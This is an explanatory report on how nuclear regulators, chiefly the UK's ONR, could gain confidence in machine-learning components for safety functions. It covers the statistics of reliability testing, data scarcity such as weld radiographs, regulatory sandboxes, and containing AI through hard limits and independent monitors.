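# Building confidence in AI for safety-critical nuclear systems: the limits of testing and the case for phased deployment

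## Nuclear safety functions and how trust in them is normally earned

Nuclear sites such as power reactors, fuel plants and waste stores rely on equipment and people to keep radioactive material under control. Operators and regulators now want to use artificial intelligence (AI) for some of that work, mostly computer models that learn from data. Before a nuclear regulator accepts conventional safety equipment, its owner has to show what the equipment does, how it can fail and roughly how often. This is hard to do for a trained model, because nobody writes out its behaviour in advance or can list it afterwards. The debate over AI in nuclear safety is mostly about what should make up for this missing evidence.

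The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) licenses nuclear sites in Great Britain. The guidance it publishes for its inspectors shows how the conventional demonstration works.

### Protection, control and advice

A safety function is a job that people or equipment must do to keep the plant safe. Engineers describe the job before they choose the equipment. ONR's *Categorisation of safety functions and classification of structures, systems and components (SSCs)* (2025) gives the top-level functions of a reactor as controlling the nuclear reaction, removing heat from the core and confining radioactive material. More specific functions follow from these.

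Shutting down a reactor is the standard example of a protection function. Instruments measure quantities such as temperature and pressure, and when one of them passes a set limit, the protection system stops the nuclear reaction, usually by dropping neutron-absorbing rods into the core. Engineers fix this simple rule in advance. The system may stand idle for years during normal operation with a defect that nobody has noticed, but it has to work the first time it is needed, because by then something else has already gone wrong.

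A control function runs all the time. For example, to keep a spent fuel pond at the right temperature, pumps circulate the water, a cooling circuit carries the heat away, and instruments track level and temperature. When control fails, someone usually finds out quickly, and there should be protection to back it up. But each failure starts a fault, so poor control places more frequent demands on the protection.

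An advisory function only informs a decision that a person makes. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC's *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and American regulators, gives the example of a control-room AI system that helps reactor operators make decisions. Wrong advice does no harm until somebody acts on it, so in principle there is time to check it. Once somebody does act on it, the effects can reach other parts of the plant. In another of the regulators' examples, an AI system analyses maintenance data for a plant's turbines, and the operator cuts some of the maintenance as a result. The turbines then trip (shut down automatically) more often, which causes reactor trips and places avoidable demands on the protection system.

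The three regulators therefore sort uses of AI by how serious a failure would be and how much the AI does without a person. They put AI-optimised control and protection in the most difficult part of their chart, where a failure would have serious consequences and there is too little time for anyone to verify the output.

A function is safety-critical if its failure would significantly affect nuclear safety, and safety-related if the effect would be minor. ONR's guides use "safety-related" a little differently. In them, a "safety system" responds to faults and has no part in normal operation, while a "safety-related system" has a role in normal operation, such as cooling the pond, that also benefits safety.

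### Layers of defence and failure numbers

No nuclear plant should depend on a single system, so designers put several independent barriers between a fault and a release of radiation. This principle is called defence in depth, and ONR divides it into five levels. The first is conservative design with proper margins, and the second is control systems and alarms that catch abnormal operation early. The third is engineered protection, such as the shutdown system. The fourth deals with a severe accident once protection has failed, and the fifth is the emergency response on and off the site. Each level must be adequate on its own, so a designer cannot use a good evacuation plan to justify a weak shutdown system.

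Safety should rely mainly on prevention, but ONR accepts that control systems are often too complex for a high safety class to be practicable. The protection systems at the third level therefore usually have to meet the most demanding requirements.

Engineers rate a protection system by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails to act correctly when needed. Control systems run continuously, so engineers rate them by failures per year instead. ONR links both measures to three classes of equipment, with Class 1 the most important to safety.

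| Class | Probability of failure on demand | Failures per year, if running continuously |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |

The main shutdown system of a reactor would normally belong in Class 1. If faults needing a shutdown occur once a year and this system fails once in 10,000 demands, an unprotected fault should happen about once in 10,000 years. A second shutdown system that fails once in 1,000 demands would reduce that to about once in ten million years, provided that the two fail independently. ONR expects a civil reactor to have at least two shutdown systems. They should be diverse, meaning that they work in different ways, so that they are more likely to fail independently.

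Redundancy is less effective for software, because two copies of a program contain the same mistakes. Software reliability is also harder to measure. Engineers have long records of how often pumps wear out, but a program fails when it meets conditions that expose a mistake in its specification or code, and it will tend to fail again whenever those conditions return.

ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023) therefore advises inspectors to accept no claim much better than three failures in ten demands, which is close to no credit, unless the owner supplies a robust justification. Even with a full justification, ONR thinks current techniques can support a claim no better than one failure in 10,000 demands for a single computer-based safety system, which rules out the more reliable end of Class 1. If diverse systems share a function of the highest category and one of them is computer-based,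 another should use no computer. If an owner claims a little credit for each of several low-integrity computer-based systems in the same fault sequence, ONR expects the combined claim to be no better than about one failure in ten demands.

### The safety case

The operator sets all this out in a safety case. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft for consultation, defines a safety case as a structured argument, with evidence, that justifies safety at each stage of an installation's life. The standard site licence requires a safety case. The licence holder owns it and cannot pass responsibility for safety to the equipment supplier.

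A safety case consists of claims, evidence, and arguments that connect them. A claim might be that a shutdown system fails no more than once in 1,000 demands, and the evidence might be the records of several thousand tests without a failure. The argument is often the weak part. In this example, it would have to show that the tests resemble real demands and that the system now installed at the plant is still the one that passed them.

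The safety case must show that the operator has reduced risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. This duty comes from the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. British courts have long read it to mean that an operator must take a further precaution unless the money, time or trouble it takes would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The law leaves the method largely to the operator, who may propose AI if the safety case supports it. Simpler technology that does the job equally well will usually be easier to justify. But CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC point out that if the AI would spare workers a radiation dose, that benefit also counts.

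ONR is revising the principles behind its assessments. ONR's *Consultation Document* (2026) covers programmable safety systems, so some of the wording that follows may change. ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026) gave December 2026 as the expected date for the final version.

### Two grounds for trusting software

ONR asks for two separate grounds for confidence in a computer-based safety system because nobody can measure software's reliability the way they measure a pump's.

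One basis for trust is production excellence, a demonstration that the makers did everything well from the first specification to the commissioned system. They must follow current standards for safety software, run a modern quality management system and test every function. People who took no part in the specification or design check the complete system against its specification, and more tests follow once it is on site and connected to the plant. If an assessor finds a weakness in the process, the owner must compensate with extra work aimed at it.

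The other ground is a set of independent confidence-building measures. A team with no tie to the supplier checks the final version of the software for faults, preferably using methods that the supplier did not, such as static analysis, which examines the code without running it. The team also reviews how the supplier designed and tested the system. It may add statistical testing, which runs the system through a long series of simulated demands that reflect the conditions it would meet in service. ONR says that about 46,000 tests with no failures are needed to support, at 99 per cent confidence, a claim that the system would fail no more than once in 10,000 demands.

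Problems in either part can undermine confidence in the other. If the independent team finds a significant number of faults, the owner has to correct them and thoroughly re-examine the production process, which is now in doubt, then repeat enough of the independent checks to restore confidence. Reactor builders use this two-part approach in practice. For example, EDF Energy (2012) set out both parts, including statistical testing, in a safety report for a new reactor.

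Adelard, a British safety consultancy, examined how this scheme would work for AI in a study for ONR, *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021). Its first criticism was of the scheme itself, because ONR's guidance leaves unclear what each part is meant to prove. Production excellence could show that the software is fit for purpose, or only that the process and its paperwork were good. The independent measures could be a second full assessment or a targeted search for weak points.

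Experienced assessors can fill such gaps with judgement when the software is of a familiar kind, but they have much less basis for judgement with AI. Adelard found that the standards for developing AI were too new for anyone to be sure what compliance proves. It was also unclear what "complete" checking would mean for a model that takes in data from many sensors at once, or which tools could carry out the thorough analysis that ONR wants.

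### What changes with machine learning

Machine learning is the kind of AI most likely to reach nuclear sites in the near future, according to Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026). In machine learning, an algorithm adjusts a model until its outputs fit a set of examples, whereas in conventional software a programmer writes the rules. To build a model that recognises leaks in camera images, developers might collect thousands of pictures, label each one "leak" or "no leak", and train the model until it reproduces the labels. They would then test it on pictures they had not used in training.

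A trained AI model is a large collection of numbers. It may perform very well, but it contains no written rule for what a leak looks like, so nobody can compare it line by line with a specification, which is much of what conventional checking involves.

A pre-trained model learns before use and then stays fixed, while a continuously learning model keeps adjusting to the data it receives in operation. Continuous learning helps where conditions change slowly, but the model in service may no longer behave like the one that was approved. Assessors would have to show that every possible change is safe, which Adelard considers infeasible in most cases. Its study therefore assumes pre-trained models unless it states otherwise.

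The AI component is only the trained model. The system containing AI also includes the sensors, the conventional equipment, any monitors that check the model's output, and the people who operate the system. A safety case has to cover the whole system, which can be safe even with an unreliable component if the rest of the design allows for that component's failures.

### The 2023 sandbox

In 2023 ONR and the Environment Agency, which regulates the environmental side of nuclear sites in England, tried this way of thinking on two AI proposals in a regulatory sandbox. In a sandbox, regulators and companies work out together how an operator could justify a new technology before anyone applies to use it. Their paper, *Pilot of a regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence in the nuclear sector*, describes the exercise as the world's first regulatory sandbox in the nuclear industry.

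A government innovation fund paid for the project, and an industry forum added money for Adelard to draft parts of a mock safety case and run the sessions. Site licensees, contractors, regulators and several universities took part, including EDF Energy, Sellafield, Rolls-Royce and the American and Canadian regulators. One proposal was for a model that helps decide which plant components to inspect for defects. The other was for AI that guides or supervises robot arms in a glovebox, a sealed enclosure for handling radioactive material.

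The mock case rested on three claims: that the system's requirements are good enough, that the system meets them at the start, and that it will continue to meet them. Participants went through the evidence each claim would need. They advised operators to deploy an AI system in phases where it could affect safety, security or the environment, to build confidence and experience. Phased deployment means starting the AI in roles with little authority or consequence and extending its role as evidence accumulates.

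ONR and the Environment Agency described this advice as a finding from two specific applications, not a formal regulatory position. It rests on the judgement of informed people who discussed the two cases in workshops, which is useful but is not data on AI in service. A follow-up sandbox with four site operators ran from September 2025 to March 2026, and ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) carries the same disclaimer. One aim of the sandbox was to move gradually towards uses with more autonomy and more serious consequences of failure. ONR (2026) concluded that the existing framework can accommodate AI, and that the safety of any particular use will depend on its design and implementation.

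The 2023 participants also judged that nobody could yet put a numerical reliability claim on an AI component, which makes the advice on phasing harder to apply. Under the conventional scheme, an owner who wants to rely more heavily on a protection system must justify a better reliability figure. Without a figure for the AI, operators need another way to judge when one phase has gone well enough to begin the next.

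## Why testing alone cannot show that an AI component is reliable enough

The obvious way to estimate an AI component's reliability is to test it many times and count the failures, as owners of nuclear plants already do for some conventional safety software. But with a trained model, there may be too few realistic tests to run, or nobody who can say for certain whether an answer was right. For any software, the number of tests needed also grows in proportion to the reliability the owner wants to claim, so testing soon becomes too expensive to support ambitious claims.

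### No complete specification

A test compares what a system does with what it should do. The specification of a conventional shutdown system gives the correct response to every combination of instrument readings, so testers know what counts as a failure. Adelard points out that people tend to use AI for jobs where nobody can write such a specification. If somebody could work out the right answer for every input in advance, a programmer could probably write ordinary software to do the job, and there would be little reason to use AI.

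The written requirement for a model is often short, such as "identify the people in this image", and the training examples define the rest. It may be unclear whether a reflection in a window or a hand at the edge of the picture counts as a person. If the designers and the people who labelled the images disagree, the model will follow the labels. It may then pass a test labelled the same way and still do something its designers did not want.

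Owners can reduce the problem by stating the requirement as a rate, because no model will meet a requirement to always be right. Adelard advises them to specify the range of inputs the model must handle and the level of performance they will accept, which might differ between large and small defects. But an owner who asks for 90 per cent accuracy accepts that the model will be wrong in up to 10 per cent of cases, usually without knowing which ones.

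### A vast input space

The number of possible greyscale images of just 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has more than 24,000 digits. Nearly all of these images are noise that no camera would record, but nobody can define exactly which ones matter. Real models often take in much larger images, or video.

Conventional software can also have more possible inputs than anyone could test, so testers usually concentrate on boundaries. If a protection system must act when a temperature reaches 300 degrees, they test 299, 300 and 301, a few extreme values and perhaps a failed sensor. They do not need to test 250, because the program contains a single comparison and an engineer can see what it will do.

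This shortcut works only if testers can find the boundaries and predict what happens between them. Adelard doubts that either condition holds for AI. The boundary between "leak" and "no leak" in a set of images may be too complicated to trace, and researchers have found models failing far from any boundary a tester would think to check. A model can classify two very similar images correctly and misclassify a third that lies between them.

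Adelard concludes that nobody could rule out defective behaviour without testing every input, and that in many cases no amount of testing would give as much confidence in an AI component as engineers expect to have in conventional software. This is convincing if the aim is to show that the model is right everywhere, but less so if the aim is to estimate how often it is wrong. A random sample of inputs can measure an average failure rate without covering the input space, just as a poll can measure opinion without interviewing the whole country. The sample does have to resemble real use, and somebody has to check whether the model's answers are correct.

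### Marking the answers

When testing a conventional protection system, a second program can calculate the correct responses from the specification and check thousands of results overnight. This is not possible for most AI applications, so a person has to label each test input with the expected answer or judge whether each output is acceptable. Adelard does not consider this practical on a large scale. Testers can save effort by using data that is already labelled, but they then have to show that it is suitable for their own plant.

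Some models output a confidence value with each answer. Adelard advises operators not to rely on these values, because there is little evidence of how they relate to the real chance that the answer is correct.

### Too few bad welds

Reactor builders inspect welds with radiographs, X-ray images that show pores, tunnel-like "wormholes" and places where the metal has not fused. In the 2025–26 sandbox, ONR and its partners discussed a proposal to have AI screen these images first. One model would pick out the images with defects, and another would decide which defects needed action. A qualified radiographer would review every image with an actionable defect but check the cleared images only occasionally. If the AI missed a defect, the weld could go into the plant unnoticed and might eventually leak radioactive material.

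Developers need radiographs of bad welds to train such a model and more to test it, but nuclear manufacturers make very few bad welds. Suppose one weld in 500 has a defect that needs action. A collection of 10,000 radiographs would then contain about 20 examples, spread over several types of defect, and the developers would want most of them for training. Overall accuracy would not show whether the model can find defects, since a model that cleared every image would be right 99.8 per cent of the time.

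The sandbox developers trained and tested the model only on images of defects. This is a reasonable way to measure how many defects the model finds, but it cannot measure how often the model would raise a false alarm on a sound weld, and nearly all the welds it inspects in service will be sound. False alarms waste time and money, and they might also gradually make radiographers less attentive.

ONR suggests that owners decide early whether they can fill the gap with data from other applications or with synthetic images. Adelard notes that a commercial or public collection may be large and varied but is unlikely to match the plant's mix of cases. Simulated data are cheap to produce, but every simulation simplifies something, and developers have little idea which small simplifications will affect the model.

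The shortage is likely to be worse for functions that matter most during an accident. Plant faults and sensor failures make up a tiny fraction of real operating data, yet they are often when the plant would rely most on the AI. Developers can include extra examples of rare events, as Adelard suggests for a leak-detection model. This may well improve the model, but it doesn't provide new evidence about accidents that have never happened at the plant.

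Developers commonly split one dataset into training and test sets, which hides any flaw that both sets share. In a medical example from Adelard, a model meant to find anomalies in radiographs learns to recognise the hospital name printed on them, because most of the positive examples came from one hospital. It could score very well on test images from the same dataset but be useless at another hospital.

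### Every correction makes a new model

When testers find a mistake in conventional software, a programmer can often change a few lines and show that the rest of the program is unaffected. Developers correct an AI model by changing its data or training method and retraining it, which can alter its response to every input, including those the old model got right. Even reordering the same training data can make a significant difference, according to Adelard, so almost any change is likely to require revalidating the whole model.

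Test data can also become less useful with reuse. If developers keep adjusting a model until it passes a particular set of tests, the model may work well on those tests and little else. They then need new test cases, which is a serious problem when the cases are images of very rare defects. Changes in the plant, such as an ageing camera, can also make old test results unreliable, even if the model stays the same.

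### How many tests without a failure

Like other software, a fixed model makes the same mistake whenever it receives the same input, so any randomness in its failures comes from which images it happens to receive. Since nobody can describe in advance which inputs a model will get wrong, Adelard considers it more practical to treat its failures as random, which lets testers use ordinary statistics.

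Suppose a system fails on each demand with probability *p*, independently of other demands. It passes one test with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is one in 1,000, the system has about a 90 per cent chance of passing 100 tests in a row. Passing all 100 is therefore very weak evidence that *p* is below one in 1,000.

To support a claim at 95 per cent confidence, the tester makes the run long enough that a system no better than the claim would have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing it:

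(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides, and remembering that they are negative, gives

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

For a claim of one failure in 1,000 demands, this is 2.9957 divided by 0.0010005, or 2,994.2, so the tester needs 2,995 tests. A claim of one failure in 10,000 requires 29,956 tests. Three divided by *p* is a good approximation.

| Claimed probability of failure on demand | Tests with no failures, 95% confidence | Tests with one failure, 95% confidence | Tests with no failures, 99% confidence |
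|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 | 44 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 47,437 | 46,050 |

The bottom right-hand figure is where ONR's 46,000 tests come from.

Ninety-five per cent confidence means only that a system that falls short of the claim would rarely do so well in the tests. It does not mean that the system has a 95 per cent chance of meeting the claim, because that chance also depends on what the assessor had good reason to believe before the tests began.

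A tester who allows for one failure from the start needs 4,742 tests, rather than 2,995, to support a claim of one in 1,000. If the tester stops at 2,995 tests with one failure, the results support a claim of only about one in 630.

These numbers apply only if nobody changes the system after the failure. The developers will want to correct the fault, and the earlier tests will then have been run on a different system. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss this problem for conventional programs. A correction can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much harm that fault could do, so the only direct way to regain confidence is to run the corrected program for a long time without a failure. For a retrained model, it is safest to restart testing from zero, because retraining may have changed all of the model's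 behaviour.

A system also has to be much more reliable than claimed to have a good chance of passing. One that fails once in 2,000 demands meets a claim of one in 1,000, but it has only about a 22 per cent chance of getting through 2,995 tests without a failure. At one failure in 10,000 demands, the chance is only 74 per cent. So the owner of an adequate system may fail the test, make an unnecessary change and have to restart the tests.

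Researchers have started to apply similar statistics to learned systems. *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) studies AI controllers that land a simulated vehicle. It compares a controller that lands safely 10 times out of 10 with one that does so 200 times out of 200. By the formula above, at 95 per cent confidence, the shorter record rules out only failure rates above about 26 per cent, while the longer one rules out rates above about 1.5 per cent.

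### What has to be true for the formula to work

The formula treats each test as separate evidence. Jiang and Yang could arrange this in their simulator by choosing new starting conditions and disturbances for every landing. Separate tests are harder to get from real plant data. A hundred video frames of the same pipe are closer to one test than to a hundred, since a model that misreads one frame will probably misread most of the others. Counting each frame as a test would make the evidence look far stronger than it is.

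The tests also have to follow the operational profile, which means that each kind of demand must be as common in the tests as it is in real use. For example, a model might fail on one in ten demands of some unusual kind and never fail on anything else. If those demands make up 1 per cent of the tests but 10 per cent of real use, the model will fail about once in 1,000 tests but about once in 100 real demands. A failure rate calculated correctly from the tests would then be ten times too low.

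For a conventional protection system, engineers can build a reasonable profile from what they know of reactor physics. The system reads a fairly small number of temperatures, pressures and similar quantities, and a simulator can produce realistic values for them in accidents that have never happened. Images are much harder to simulate well enough. In the 2023 sandbox described by ONR and the Environment Agency, participants thought small differences in lighting or temperature could change a model's performance significantly. They suggested that some acceptance tests that suppliers normally carry out in the factory might have to take place on site instead.

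The formula also requires a person or system that can always tell a right answer from a wrong one. If a human expert mislabeled one test image in 100, even a flawless model would appear to fail about 30 times in 2,995 tests. The testers would have to review each apparent failure and decide whether the model or the expert was wrong, and they would be tempted to excuse the model too often.

An error that the expert and the model share is worse, because these tests cannot detect it. If inspectors habitually overlook a faint kind of crack, they will leave it out of the training labels, and the model will learn to ignore it. When the same inspectors label the test images, the model's answers will agree with theirs. More tests of this sort would not help; someone would have to cut open the welds or inspect them by a different method.

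The last condition is that the system stays the same during the tests and afterwards. A pre-trained model meets this condition fairly well because it stays fixed in use. The condition no longer holds when developers retrain the model, or when its surroundings change enough to alter the inputs.

A frozen AI model can meet the last condition, and careful sampling can satisfy the independence condition. The conditions on the profile and the judge are harder to meet, especially for rare and dangerous events.

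### The limits that researchers found in 1993

Proving high reliability by testing was difficult long before the current interest in AI. In 1993 two pairs of researchers published estimates of how much reliability testing could demonstrate for conventional software. They focused mainly on very high requirements, such as the rule that civil aircraft systems should have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours.

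In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about ten billion hours, or more than 1.1 million years, on average before failing. If testers ran 10,000 copies at once, they would still wait about 114 years on average to see the first failure.

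Littlewood and Strigini asked what an observer could reasonably believe after a period without failures. They used Bayesian statistics, in which the observer starts with a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it as evidence comes in. For an observer who starts from complete ignorance, in a particular mathematical sense, the result is very simple. If a program has run for a time *t*₀ without failing, the chance that it will run for a further time *t* without failing is

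*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance that the program will last another 1,000 hours, but only a 10 per cent chance that it will last another 9,000. For an even chance of a billion hours without failure, the observer must already have seen a billion. An observer who starts with a more favourable belief can do better, but the conclusion then rests mostly on that belief. In one of the paper's examples, an observer who can run only 1,000 hours of tests and wants even odds of a million hours without failure must believe in roughly the million-hour figure before the tests begin.

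Both pairs of researchers also looked for ways round the problem, such as using the history of debugging. As developers find and correct faults, the program fails less often, and they can extend the trend to estimate how reliable it has become. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from testing a command and control system, the total running time increased almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the estimated average time to the next failure increased less than fourfold. Large faults tend to show up early, and the remaining ones are harder to find and matter less individually. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

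Butler and Finelli took the trend in failure rates for six experimental programs as bugs were removed, and extended it to the rate that an aircraft would need. One program failed on about 98 per cent of inputs after the developers had removed the first bug, and on less than 0.1 per cent after they had removed six. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take around 340,000 years.

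Another idea was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote, but such versions do not fail independently. If they did, and each of three versions failed once in a million runs, two would fail together only about three times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found many more shared failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently. Part of the reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so one version's failure makes another's more likely. To find out how often versions fail together, testers would need to observe the joint failures, which takes as long as testing a single very reliable program.

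The same objection applies to AI models that vote. Developers can vary the models by training them on different subsets of the data or by changing the order of the data, but Adelard warns that the effects are unpredictable and that each version would need its own tests. If the training data contain a mistake, all the models may learn it.

A good development process provides only limited evidence that a system is reliable enough. Suppose a company has used the same method on ten projects, and all ten reached the required reliability. Assuming no prior knowledge of how often the method succeeds, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of success on the next project at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is 11 out of 12, or about 92 per cent. That is far too low to support a claim of one failure in a billion. Developers of nuclear AI do not yet have ten comparable successes.

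Testing may still be useful when the required reliability is less extreme. In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complained that other authors had wrongly credited them with proposing fixed limits, such as a failure probability of one in 10,000 or one in 100,000. The level of reliability that testing can support depends on the system, the available evidence and how much the owner can afford to spend.

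### Why nuclear protection software is easier to test

Reactor protection needs less extreme reliability figures for each system, and demands are rare, which also shortens testing. Butler and Finelli calculated how testing time depends on how often a system receives an input, keeping the same one-in-a-billion target and assuming that each test takes a tenth of a second. A system with ten inputs a second would need more than a million years of testing, while one with a single input a month would need 16 days.

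They treated this as a curiosity, because they were interested in systems such as flight controls, which cannot wait a month between inputs. They also warned that each test of a slow system usually takes much longer than a tenth of a second, and that somebody has to check the answers. But a reactor shutdown system is close to the favourable case. It may face a real demand about once a year, and a test rig can simulate thousands of demands in a row. If each simulated demand takes a minute, 29,956 tests take about three weeks.

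Statistical testing is an accepted part of conventional safety engineering. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety electronics and software, highly recommends statistical testing for validating software at the most demanding of its four safety integrity levels. The standard also recognises that extremely high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

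Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear regulatory guidance from the early 1990s that nobody should assume safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. ONR still uses the same limit for a single computer-based system.

The requirements for whole protection systems go far beyond this. Sizewell B, a British reactor from the 1990s, needed protection that would fail no more than once in ten million demands, according to Littlewood and Strigini. For the UK EPR, a newer reactor design, the figure was one in a billion. By the formula, demonstrating these figures would take about 30 million tests without a failure for Sizewell B and three billion for the UK EPR. If engineers can claim only that the software fails no more than once in 10,000 demands, meeting the Sizewell B requirement takes other protection that fails independently of the software, and no more than once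 in 1,000 demands. Engineers have to use the design to argue that the failures are independent, since they cannot test for this.

Computing has become much cheaper since 1993, and Littlewood and Strigini accept that very long series of simulated tests are now feasible. But they think that after a few million successful tests, the assessor has less reason to worry about bad luck and more reason to suspect faulty test equipment or a mistake in the program that marked the answers.

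The hardest parts of testing AI are choosing realistic inputs and judging whether the outputs are correct. For a shutdown system that compares readings with fixed limits, the outputs can be checked in a simple and trustworthy way. For a model that interprets images or predicts the state of a component, the check may depend on an expert who has many radiographs to review and may make mistakes when tired. More computing power would let developers run the model on a billion synthetic images, but they still would not know whether the images were realistic.

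### Modest claims for a narrow model

There is still a good case that testing can support a modest claim for a narrow, single-task model. The weld model is probably the best example. Its developers intend to freeze it after training. Its output is simple, and ONR observes that a person can check it more easily than the output of a general-purpose generative model. Weld specialists also know a lot about which defects occur and what they look like, so they can judge whether a set of test images leaves something out.

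The target is modest too. The developers want to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the system finds at least 90 per cent of the defects that need action, which is the current industry standard. By the formula, 29 test images of such defects are enough if the system finds all of them, and 46 are enough if it misses one. Even separate evidence for pores, wormholes and lack of fusion would take only 87 images. Another proposal in the same sandbox was for a model that uses video of falling drops to judge how runny radioactive sludge is. Its preliminary target was to get at least two out of every three drops right.

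Human inspectors also miss defects. For the inspection proposal in the 2023 sandbox, ONR and the Environment Agency put the existing inspectors' chance of detecting a defect at around 90 per cent. Nuclear plants accept this rate because they have other layers of defence, so it would be odd to refuse to consider a machine with the same measured rate.

Many of the obstacles above also matter less for this kind of claim, because counting how many defects the model finds in a fair sample doesn't require a complete specification or a way to predict the model's behaviour between two images.

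Participants in the 2023 sandbox, however, judged that nobody could yet make a numerical reliability claim for an AI component. ONR and the Environment Agency report that this judgement was consistent with earlier, unsuccessful attempts to assign a safety integrity level to AI. Participants also feared that reliability numbers could encourage the wrong behaviour, presumably because people would rely on the number and forget the doubts behind it. They considered rigorous testing essential, but thought it might not be enough on its own to support a reliability claim.

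The judgement came out of a workshop on the robotic glovebox, a much harder case than sorting radiographs because the robot's actions affect what it encounters next and far more can go wrong. But the two regulators repeated the finding in their general conclusions, for AI components of any kind. Workshop participants also accepted that robots with many hours of industrial use might be able to draw on that record to support more modest reliability claims, which suggests that they did not object to numerical claims as such.

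The two positions are closer than they look, because a test score is not the same as a reliability claim. If the weld model finds all 29 defects in a test, its developers can say with 95 per cent confidence that it finds at least 90 per cent of defects like those. A safety case needs the same statement about the welds that a particular factory will produce over the next few years. To justify that statement, the owner has to argue that the test defects were typical in type and size, that the radiographs were of similar quality and that the experts labelled them correctly. If weld specialists can make that argument well, refusing to accept any number seems too strict. It is hard to imagine how anyone could make that argument for a model that must recognise an accident nobody has seen.

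Even where the argument works, it supports only modest claims of reliability. A miss rate of one in 10 only just reaches Class 3, the lowest of ONR's three classes. To claim that the weld model misses no more than one defect in 1,000, the developers would need to test it on 2,995 images of actionable defects, and it would have to find every one. If one weld in 500 has such a defect, they would have to radiograph about 1.5 million welds to collect those images.

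## The view that the AI should be assumed to fail and the system around it made safe

If nobody can put a defensible failure rate on an AI component, its owner can try to write a safety case that doesn't need one. The designers assume the AI will fail and design the rest of the system so that the failure does no serious harm. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, describe the aim as "safe use of AI" rather than "safe AI". They complain that the more AI a system contains, the more its assessors concentrate on the AI, when they should be examining the whole system.

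Nuclear engineers already design plants to allow for the failure of any one barrier, a principle called defence in depth. The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC suggest that confidence in an AI system may have to come from its architecture, meaning how designers connect the AI to other equipment. Adelard considers it very unlikely that anyone could build enough confidence in the AI component alone. Bloomfield has also worked at Adelard, so Bloomfield and Adelard are not independent sources.

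### A failure probability of one

The 2023 sandbox turned this view into a rule for calculations. ONR and the Environment Agency advised users to set an AI component's probability of failure to 1 where its failure could have significant consequences. Under this rule, the owner may claim no safety credit for the times when the AI is right, even though nobody expects it to be wrong every time. The regulators called this a reasonable level of conservatism until there are ways to assess the uncertainty in AI, so they left room to relax it.

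Assigning the AI a failure probability of 1 doesn't specify what it does when it fails. An AI that controls a valve might leave it where it is, or open it fully at the worst possible moment. Designers therefore have to find the most harmful output the AI could produce and check that the system can cope with it. They can do this for a single valve, but Adelard doubts that anyone could list the possible actions of an AI that plans long sequences of them, let alone pick out the safe ones. Unless assurance improves a great deal, Adelard would limit such an AI to work with no safety significance or to uses where something outside the AI constrains it, such as controlling a robot in an enclosed space.

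Adelard describes three arguments an owner could make about a hazard: that the system is safe whatever the AI does, that other components or people will catch a dangerous output before it causes harm, or that the AI adds a risk but removes a larger one. An owner can use different arguments for different hazards in the same system.

### Hard limits

The simplest protection is to limit what the AI can do. Suppose an AI adjusts the flow of cooling water to save energy. Engineers work out the range of safe flows, and a conventional controller or a mechanical stop on the valve prevents any flow outside that range. Whatever flow the AI requests, the safety case depends only on the range and the device that enforces it.

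If the AI sets several quantities at once, every combination within their ranges has to be safe, so this approach works best for simple outputs. Engineers may also have to limit how quickly the AI can change a setting. Adelard warns that AI can be unusually sensitive to noise in its inputs, which may make its output swing back and forth even when conditions are steady.

Adelard points out that the same limits would make a random number generator safe. The owner can use them to show that the risk is tolerable, but to show that it is ALARP, the owner must also explain why the AI is better than a conventional controller. That still takes evidence about the AI's performance, though showing that an AI usually saves energy is much easier than showing that it never does anything dangerous.

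### Monitors and safe states

Fixed limits are not enough when the safe range depends on circumstances. Designers can then add a monitor, an independent device or program that checks what is happening and can force the system into a safe state. Adelard divides monitors into three kinds according to what they check.

An environment monitor checks that the AI is within its operating domain, the range of conditions in which it is meant to work. A temperature is easy to check, but a condition such as "adequate lighting" in a photograph is hard. Installing more lamps and a light meter may be simpler. Researchers are also developing programs that detect inputs unlike the training data, but Adelard advises against relying on them heavily. In the 2023 sandbox, participants thought it would be difficult to train an AI to recognise that its camera or lighting had failed, so they wanted non-AI protection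 against such faults.

Health monitors look for signs of uncertainty inside the AI. They are usually part of the AI or depend on its outputs, so they share many of its weaknesses.

A behaviour monitor checks the AI's outputs or their effects against rules that engineers know to be safe. For example, an interlock might prevent two valves in a cooling system from being open at the same time.

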